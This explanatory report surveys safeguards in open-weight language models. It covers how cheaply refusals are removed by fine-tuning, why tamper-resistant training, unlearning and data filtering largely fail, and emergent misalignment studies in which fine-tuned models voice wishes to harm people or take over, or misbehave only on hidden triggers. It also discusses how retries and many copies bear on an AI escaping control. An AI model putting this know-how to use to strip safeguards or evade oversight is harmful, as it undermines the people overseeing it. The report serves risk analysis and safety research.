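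Some derivatives are made specifically to remove safeguards. 10a Labs cite a study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 models stripped of safeguards, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety "even when users do not intend to", according to the title of a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, which 10a Labs also cite. A law firm that trains a model on its own contracts could therefore remove some of the model's refusals without noticing, since its lawyers would have no reason to test them.

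Tests of dangerous abilities can also go out of date if somebody trains the model further or gives it better tools, such as the harnesses that helped open models find software bugs. Developers can try to anticipate this by fine-tuning and scaffolding the model before release and testing the result, which is more useful than testing the original alone. But they can't try every dataset, merge and tool that people will come up with later.

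How much retesting a derivative needs depends on how its maker changed the original. A compressed copy will usually behave much like the original, so a short check may be enough. Further training on sensitive material, or a merge with a model of unknown origin, calls for something closer to a new evaluation. If testers discover that a base model writes insecure code or has a hidden trigger, everyone using a derivative has good reason to check for the same defect. But a clean result for the base model is only weak evidence about a modified version.

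Nobody can test all the derivatives. Qwen alone gains about 200 a day, many from people who publish one model and never return. Because downloads are so concentrated, evaluators could cover most ordinary use by testing a small fraction of models, although 1.5% of the summer total is still about 44,000 repositories. Testing the most popular models first would be a reasonable way to protect typical users, but much less useful for finding a dangerous model that only a few people want.

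## How safeguards are removed and what makes removal harder

More than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face have published models with weakened refusals, so someone who wants such a model rarely has to make it. A safeguard in published weights therefore has to hold against the most capable person willing to remove it and share the result, because everyone else can then download the modified model. No safeguard that researchers have tested rigorously has met this standard, though some take far longer to undo than others.

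### Around the model or in the weights

Some safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, are separate from the model, and anyone with the weights can run it without them. Developers still have good reason to publish filters. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, filters can protect against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and downstream developers can build them into products. A company making a homework helper from an open model would probably want one.

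Other safeguards are in the weights, so nobody can remove them without altering the model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Other methods try to make the model unable to help, either by suppressing the relevant knowledge once the model has learned it or by keeping it out of the training data. Researchers call it tampering when someone undermines a safeguard by changing the weights or interfering with the model's internal calculations as it runs. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such tampering.

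### Why refusals are easy to undo

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant and to refuse some requests. This later training mostly changes how the model uses that knowledge, so a model that refuses to discuss a poison may contain as much information about it as a model that answers.

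*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper, and it needs few examples because it doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

OpenAI's released gpt-oss-120b model scored zero on one biology test with written answers because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company then trained a copy by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

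Removing refusals has been cheap for years. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the one with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 on a single chip. Researchers have since designed safeguards to survive fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack long enough to defeat the better ones may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The expertise required used to be a bigger obstacle than money, but a tool that removes refusals with one command has eliminated much of that obstacle.

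### Training models to resist tampering

One way to make a safeguard harder to remove is to train the model against simulated attacks. The developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model to remove the safeguard, then adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced one such method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They reported that it was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried, and concluded that progress on the problem was possible.

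Other researchers soon had less success with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using it because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

An attacker trying to remove a safeguard of this kind can vary the training material, the length of the training and many technical choices, and an attack that fails with one combination may work with another. So when a test attack fails, the safeguard may be strong or the tester may have chosen a poor combination. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows through several case studies that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. It recommends that researchers limit their claims to well-defined threats that they have examined rigorously.

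Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the field. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps. A step is one update of the weights and usually uses several examples, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the other researchers' results are clearly worse.

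*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to make such tests depend less on luck. The researchers ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences, and searched through many versions of each attack for the most damaging one. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (full and convincing help). They excluded any version that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. Without that limit the results would be misleading, because crude tampering can badly damage a model's abilities. When the researchers lifted it, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%, so the model might not be much help to a criminal even though it would comply with the request.

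For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the same model without the defence. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much ability, and few people would use it.

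The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used less training and only a little harmful material. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence against this attack, it cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, and one of the defences reduced that damage somewhat. Such defences may therefore help people who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes, but they offer very little protection against someone who wants to remove the refusals.

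Unlearning is a more ambitious approach that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. One common method scrambles the model's internal representation of text on a forbidden subject while trying to leave everything else unchanged. The model then does badly on questions about that subject, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo current methods in minutes with just dozens of training examples. Circuit breaking, a related method, fared even worse in one respect, because its protection rapidly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary text unrelated to biology. Since the knowledge returned without new training on the subject, it must still have been in the weights.

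Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for open-weight models, and their main concern is tampering. Ten of the problems are about choosing training data, training models to resist changes, and testing whether they do. The rest concern gradual release and ways to trace models after publication. A developer could, for example, publish most of a model's layers and keep the others on its own servers, where it could still monitor requests. But attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, at least in the small models that researchers have studied, and the traffic between user and server makes the model slower to use. Developers could much more easily start fine-tuning their models adversarially before release and reporting it, but as far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had done so.

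### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing knowledge from a trained model works badly, so a developer can instead try not to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by building several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design but differed in what the researchers had removed from the training text.

The stronger of the two filters used a list of terms connected with biological threats and removed every document that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase, including a lot of harmless biology. The weaker filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier was used to recheck the flagged documents, and many were restored. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

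To measure the result without dangerous material, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to bioweapons, such as virology and genetic engineering. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores in other subjects were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

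Then the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. These attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which someone could probably rent for about $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much in absolute terms. They think good training material may be the real bottleneck, since the harmless question set and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That may be right for a lone attacker, but if one person assembled such a collection and shared it, others could use it too.

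Filtering has a more obvious weakness, which is that a model can still use information it is given, even if it never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly on their own but well when given the right summary. An agent with a search tool could find such texts by itself. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, so the two defences seemed to complement each other. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the text.

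How much this matters in practice is unclear. If the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model may add little. Serious projects also take more than looking up individual facts. Human experts are better than beginners at searching in their own field, because they know what to look for and can recognise a bad source. Casper and colleagues expect the same might be true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would still be at a disadvantage with a search tool.

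O'Brien and colleagues also tried to misinform the models, not just keep them ignorant, by mixing false information about biological threats into the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the models often scored higher on the test. The researchers suspect the fake documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

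OpenAI used an existing filter to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, from gpt-oss's training data, and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing and gave them the same biology tests. The two did about equally well despite the difference in their training data.

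Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how much data they removed. If a fact appears in fifty training documents instead of a hundred, a model will probably still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document, while the gpt-oss comparison is mostly a test of removing half. That comparison shows that a developer can report having filtered biology data when the filtering had hardly any effect. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' documentation often leaves out how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell thorough filtering from filtering that had little effect.

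How well filtering works also depends on the subject. In the studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed, it worked best for whole fields of science or engineering, and much less well for narrow scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents. A model can't work out a laboratory protocol from novels and cookery blogs, but it can easily learn from them how to be insulting. Some models trained on less toxic text were even easier to trick into bad behaviour afterwards, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

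Filtering is particularly difficult for cybersecurity. Removing everything a model could use to attack software would also remove much of what it needs to write and repair software, and programming is one of the main reasons people want these models. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate the two kinds of knowledge. Even if filtering proves to be a good safeguard against biological misuse, it may do little to prevent hacking.

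### Finer filters and active suppression

Two studies from 2026 improve on document filtering, though only in small models. Both use medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models this small can't do anything dangerous enough to measure.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. If a news story about a war contained two sentences about a disease, their filter could hide those sentences and keep the rest. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

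Rathi and Radford also found evidence that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. They trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. But the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. They think the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easy to learn.

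Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training against the unwanted subject. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data, then at regular intervals during pretraining updated the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. In their largest model, with about a billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone. In the smallest model, the attacker needed only three times as much, so the method may work even better in models larger than those tested.

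The absolute amounts of text needed are small, however, and are only a minor inconvenience for anyone who can fine-tune a model. After filtering alone, the largest model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical text, the length of a short book. With suppression, it took about 2.1 million tokens, or perhaps fifteen to twenty books.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the attack as successful once the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Much of that ability is vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a much larger model could answer questions about specific facts. A criminal needs the facts, so the second measure seems closer to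 the danger, but answering multiple-choice questions still falls far short of being able to build a working weapon.

### Missing knowledge and a model's goals

All of this applies mainly to misuse. A model without detailed knowledge of pathogens is less useful to someone who wants to make one, even if that person removes its refusals. Loss of control would depend more on abilities such as planning and writing code, which a developer can't filter out of a useful model. Lacking knowledge of virology also doesn't make a model less likely to misuse the abilities it has.

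Removing text in which people or machines behave badly may not give a model good character, since the toxicity results suggest that tendencies, unlike facts, don't depend on a small set of documents. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned a model until it was broadly misaligned and had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911, but another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. No filter for harmful content would have caught those sequences, because they contained none.

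### When fine-tuning changes more than its target

The misaligned model in that experiment was based on a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The training data contained nothing else objectionable, but when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model began to give malicious advice, express a wish to harm people and talk about taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

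The effect doesn't seem to come from training on code in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models trained on secure code didn't show it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it as teaching material. One explanation is that a model can fit the training examples either by learning only to write bad code or by becoming worse in general, and that the general solution is more stable and fits the data better.

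The effect is real, but early figures probably overstated it. The original study reported misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had chosen for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports these figures and repeats the experiment on GPT-4o and then on 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. It compares versions of each open model trained on secure and insecure code, so that any harm from fine-tuning in general would cancel out.

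GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and three more in one run. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do after a betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun, while the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that good training practice can prevent emergent misalignment. But a fine-tuner has to know about the problem and test for it at several points during training, which many casual fine-tuners are unlikely to do. The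 two consistently affected models both had more than 200 billion weights. Large models are usually more capable, so the effect may be most common in the models that would matter most for a critical attempt.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, a difference that a single score can miss. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, which again suggests that the content of the training causes the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning itself.

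Better pretraining data doesn't reliably prevent narrow fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues with four versions of the pretraining data. All four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best before it. Some later remedies partly hide the misalignment, so that the model passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains a particular trigger, which may be harmless in itself.

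Domingues and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as related to emergent misalignment but distinct from it. A model that has stopped refusing does what its user asks, including harmful things, while an emergently misaligned model may harm a user who asked for something harmless. The evidence doesn't show that the thousands of models with their refusals removed are misaligned in this wider sense.

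It is unclear whether removing a model's refusals also causes broader misalignment, and the result may well depend on the method. Training a model to obey openly harmful requests resembles the teaching-material case, in which the user asked for the insecure code and the model otherwise stayed normal. But researchers have also produced emergent misalignment by training models on harmful content, which is roughly how some people remove refusals. OpenAI's copy of gpt-oss kept its general abilities after losing its refusals, but ability tests don't measure whether a model has become less honest or more hostile.

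None of these studies isolates whether removing a model's refusals changes its other behaviour. A direct test would remove the refusals from several large models by different methods, change nothing else, and measure behaviours such as deception before and after. Without such a test, a developer who builds an agent on a model with its refusals removed has little basis for assuming that it otherwise behaves like the original.

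## How much capability downstream builders can add

Removing a model's refusals mostly gives people access to abilities it already had. If a released model is below the critical level, a derivative of it can be a critical attempt only if somebody adds enough capability to reach that level. Call the released model's capability L, the most that builders can add g, and the critical level T. Builders can reach the critical level if L + g ≥ T, so a developer that has measured only L, and found it below T, doesn't yet know whether they can. This is a simplification, because capability isn't really a single number. Someone who makes a model much better at programming may not make it any better at biology.

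Builders can train a model further, give it better software and tools, let it compute for longer on each task, or run many copies together. These methods differ greatly in cost and in the quality of the evidence for how much capability they add.

### A common unit for different gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares different kinds of improvement by how much extra training computation would have had the same effect. If enhancing a model trained with computation C makes it perform as well as an unenhanced model trained with computation C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

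Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing the training computation more than 20-fold, and the fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

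Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They took their figures from other people's papers and don't have much confidence in any single one. The gains were also mostly specific to one kind of task, whereas more training tends to help with everything.

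These multipliers probably overstate what a builder can add to a current model. In 2023, builders often added step-by-step reasoning and tool use after a model's release. Developers now train models to do both before release, so builders have fewer easy improvements left to make.

### Further training

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has improved an open model about as much as any outsider is known to have done. It started with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued the pretraining, with an emphasis on code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Rush adds in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the better the model became at predicting text during the continued pretraining,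 the more it gained from reinforcement learning. The resulting model, Composer 2, scored at frontier levels on public programming tests.

Two months later, in May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it had built from the same Kimi weights with 25 times as many synthetic practice tasks. Digital Applied's *Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that the model scored 11, 6 and 7 percentage points higher than Composer 2 on three programming tests. On the first, it scored 63.2%, compared with 64.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Cursor wrote that test, so the test may favour its model, but the other two are public.

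According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training made up 85% of the computation that went into Composer 2.5, about 5.7 times as much as Moonshot used to train the base model. By that measure, the open weights saved Cursor only about 15% of the computation, though they also saved it a lot of time and research. A builder that can add this much ability is already close to being able to train its own base model. Cursor is now training one with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation.

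Composer 2.5, one of the strongest known derivatives of an open model, is closed. Cursor offers it only inside its own product, so a count of Hugging Face uploads would not include it.

### Scaffolds and computation at run time

Small budgets can also produce measurable gains, at least on easy tasks. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested an open model with 32 billion weights on security puzzles from a competition for high-school students. They improved the agent without a stronger model or outside knowledge. In some experiments they trained the model on its own successful attempts, and in others they had it redesign its own scaffold, allowed it more steps, or let it try again. By renting one H100 chip for eight hours, at a cost of about $16, they could raise the score by more than 40% relative to the starting point. The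 test set had only 36 puzzles, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Trying again is the simplest way to use more computation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Wei and colleagues found that each further attempt added less.

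Retrying also requires the agent to recognise success and start afresh after a failure. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can reset it as often as they like, but on a live network, failed attempts may lock accounts or alert the defenders. An AI system trying to take control from people would be in a similar position, since they might shut it down after a failed attempt. So a high success rate over hundreds of retries is weak evidence that a system could disempower humanity.

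The value of a better scaffold varies just as much. In the earlier bug-finding comparison, a good scaffold closed most of the gap between open models and a leading closed one, but the scaffolds OpenAI tried with gpt-oss barely improved its performance. Scaffolds presumably help most when a model can do each step of a task but loses track of the overall task, and least when it can't do one of the steps.

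Running models is also becoming cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. A person with a fixed budget could therefore make about 60 times as many attempts with a model of that ability.

### Many copies working together

Someone who holds the weights can run as many copies as their chips allow and divide a project among them. The speedup depends on how much of the work the copies can do at the same time. If a fraction f can be shared among n copies and the rest has to be done in order, the work goes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. With f = 0.9, 100 copies make the work about nine times as fast, and adding more copies can't make it more than ten times as fast.

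Running many copies of a model can speed up work, but it may not help with a step that every copy fails. OpenAI tested a simple way of combining copies, in which several copies of gpt-oss answered a biology question independently and the most common answer was used. This didn't improve the scores.

There are few measurements of how large teams of open models perform on long projects. This is a serious gap because the number of agents could matter a lot for loss of control. On Carlsmith's definition, a set of systems can have a decisive strategic advantage even if no single member does. A thousand competent copies that share information could do things that one copy couldn't finish in time, and a developer that tests one agent at a time would miss this.

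### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make a copy as dangerous as possible. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best internal methods to do what this attacker might do.

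They studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third category of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and unlikely to get much closer with a little more training.

For biology, the researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it to search the web, and gave it specialist material, some of which a beginner couldn't have put together. The model's scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It was very good at answering written questions, but still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

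The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

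The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but not by much. On the SecureBio tests, it was three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web search. On most of the biology tests, some other open model did about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead.

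The cybersecurity training helped very little. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 security challenges, but its improvement on professional-level ones was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where an agent has to chain many steps together, every model they tested scored zero without hints. Other methods, including repeated sampling within a task and training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, using tools badly and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from gaps in security knowledge.

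Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI cited the results as one reason for going ahead.

### Thinking Machines' study of Inkling

In July 2026 Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published a much larger model, Inkling, with 975 billion weights. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal safety tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to find the model's worst-case capabilities. Versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave no new uplift and performed about as well as other open models. These results helped persuade the company that the release would add little risk.

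The tests of Inkling covered more than OpenAI's. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) rates the model materially below the frontier in abilities relevant to loss of control. But the card mentions versions with weakened refusals only in connection with weapons and cyberattacks. Testing those versions doesn't show how much better the model could become at planning, programming or evading oversight if somebody trained it for months.

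The card's results give some reason to think that downstream builders could make Inkling much more capable. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests extended work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8%, compared with 89.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K2.5 scored only 51.3%, yet Cursor had already turned it into a model that rivalled the leading closed models at programming. A builder with Cursor's resources could probably do something similar with Inkling.

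### Whether a developer's study sets a ceiling

The best score a developer reports from fine-tuning its own model is a lower bound on what outsiders can achieve. How close it is to the maximum depends on how hard the developer searched compared with everyone who will have the weights later.

OpenAI's search for ways to make gpt-oss more capable was probably better than most outsiders could have managed at the time. Few outsiders had comparable training methods, staff or data, and gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so a little more was unlikely to improve it much. Several methods all produced small gains in cybersecurity, which is decent evidence that no easy gains were left.

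But Wallace and colleagues list several things they didn't do. Their scaffolds were basic, and they expected that more elaborate ones, in which an agent delegates parts of a task, could do better. Their training sets were small. They also did no further pretraining, which was half of Cursor's recipe, so they didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Some of the failures they saw, such as misjudging time limits, look partly correctable with better software.

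Downstream builders can keep looking for improvements for as long as anyone is interested, using new training techniques, cheaper chips and stronger models to learn from as they appear. Casper and colleagues note that small amounts of fine-tuning and longer reasoning have already lifted some models well above their advertised abilities, and that researchers don't understand this hidden potential well in open models. Most of the thousands of independent builders will find nothing, but anyone who finds a large improvement can publish it.

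Zhang argues that developers should state how much skill, money and time they assume attackers have. OpenAI did this for skill and money, but its conclusion might not hold for a government with a billion dollars or a group willing to take until 2028. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

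Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means treating a model as dangerous somewhat before it reaches the dangerous level. In terms of the inequality, the developer acts when L reaches T minus its estimate of g. The developer of a closed model can revise that estimate as new methods appear, but the buffer for an open model has to cover every improvement people will make for as long as the model is worth using. The gpt-oss results would justify a fairly small buffer for cybersecurity, while Cursor's results would justify a much larger one for programming.

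Outside researchers could narrow the uncertainty by continuing to search for hidden capability gains after release. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open models. If researchers found a large gain, the developer could account for it only in its next release.

### What it costs to run and retrain a very large model

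Money limits how many people can do any of this with the most capable models. For example, according to the hardware requirements Thinking Machines published for Inkling, the compressed version runs on eight Nvidia H200 chips and the full version on sixteen. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, lists the H200 at $2.60 an hour and the older H100 at $2.00.

The chip time needed to train Inkling can be estimated from the number of arithmetic operations. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for each token, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists its training data as 45 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so the total is 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, training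 takes about 7.7 million H100-hours.

Fine-tuning needs far less computation but a lot of memory. Training an adapter takes little more hardware than running the model. Training all the weights in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for a total of 15.6 terabytes, which is the memory of about 112 H200s.

| What somebody does with a model like Inkling | Chips | Approximate rental cost |
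|---|---|---|
| Run a compressed copy for a day | 8 H200s | $500 |
| Train an adapter for a day | 16 to 32 H200s | $1,000 to $2,000 |
| Fine-tune all the weights for a week | 112 H200s | $49,000 |
| Retrain with a tenth of the original computation | 770,000 H100-hours | $1.5 million |
| Repeat the original training | 7.7 million H100-hours | $15 million |
| Retrain with 5.7 times the original computation, as Cursor did with Kimi | 44 million H100-hours | $87 million |

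These rough estimates cover only chips. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, so a builder could easily pay three times as much. Staff, data and failed experiments cost extra, which helps explain why developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars when repeating one training run might cost $15 million. A builder would need about 20,000 chips to use 44 million chip-hours in three months, and large clusters are hard to get at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent one to trying to buy drugs.

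Nobody has counted the people who could take each of these steps, but the number probably falls steeply as the price rises. Millions of people could afford to run the model for an hour or a day, or to pay a host to run it. Many thousands of companies, universities and wealthy individuals could afford a week of full fine-tuning, though fewer have the skill to do it well. Perhaps a few thousand actors could spend $1.5 million on retraining, almost all of them funded companies, governments and the richest criminal groups. There may be only a few dozen that could spend $87 million, and most of those could train their own model.

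Hosted training services make the middle steps easier. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, had added Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Customers can fine-tune it without assembling a cluster, but someone who wants to hide a dangerous project would still have to find chips elsewhere.

Money also limits the number of copies. At these prices, $1 million would rent a thousand eight-chip servers for two days, if that many were available. People with less money can use smaller models, but these are less capable. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server was ten points below the top score on a general capability index, and the best one for a single chip was 23 points below.

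### Whether outsiders can improve on a frontier model

One reassuring view is that outsiders can't improve a frontier model because its developer has already done everything a smaller group could do. If that were right, g would be close to zero for the strongest models, and the released version would be about as capable as anything built from it.

Cursor's work is strong evidence against this view for programming, because it improved Kimi K2.5 well beyond what Moonshot had achieved. But Cursor had a lot of money, valuable data from its own product, and a base model some way behind the leading closed models. Its success doesn't prove that a small group could make the world's best model better overall, and the gpt-oss results suggest that a modest amount of further training usually wouldn't do so.

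AI systems that can do AI research might change that, because they could supply the expertise that small groups lack. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests this by giving an AI agent a small model that has only been pretrained, and ten hours on one H100 to make it good at a particular task. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

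Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, gives results for one of the small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The untrained version scored 4.5% and Alibaba's own finished version scored 44.8%. A version trained by an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap, for perhaps $20 of chip rental plus the cost of running the agent. It also beat Alibaba's version on a test of using software tools, by 93.5% to 84%. These results aren't directly comparable with the March average, which covers several small models.

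The agent running the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 30.3%, almost the same as the 30.8% scored by the one running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. People can therefore download a fairly good automated fine-tuner as well as the model they want to fine-tune. Kimi K3's results were uneven, though, and the model it produced scored zero on the tool-use test.

Builders are also working to improve these agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several scaffolds that raise scores on the same benchmark by organising the search for data and recording what worked. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks for training a model to do this work, so that the skill is in the weights and depends less on the scaffold. Once somebody publishes such weights, anyone can use the skill without paying to develop it.

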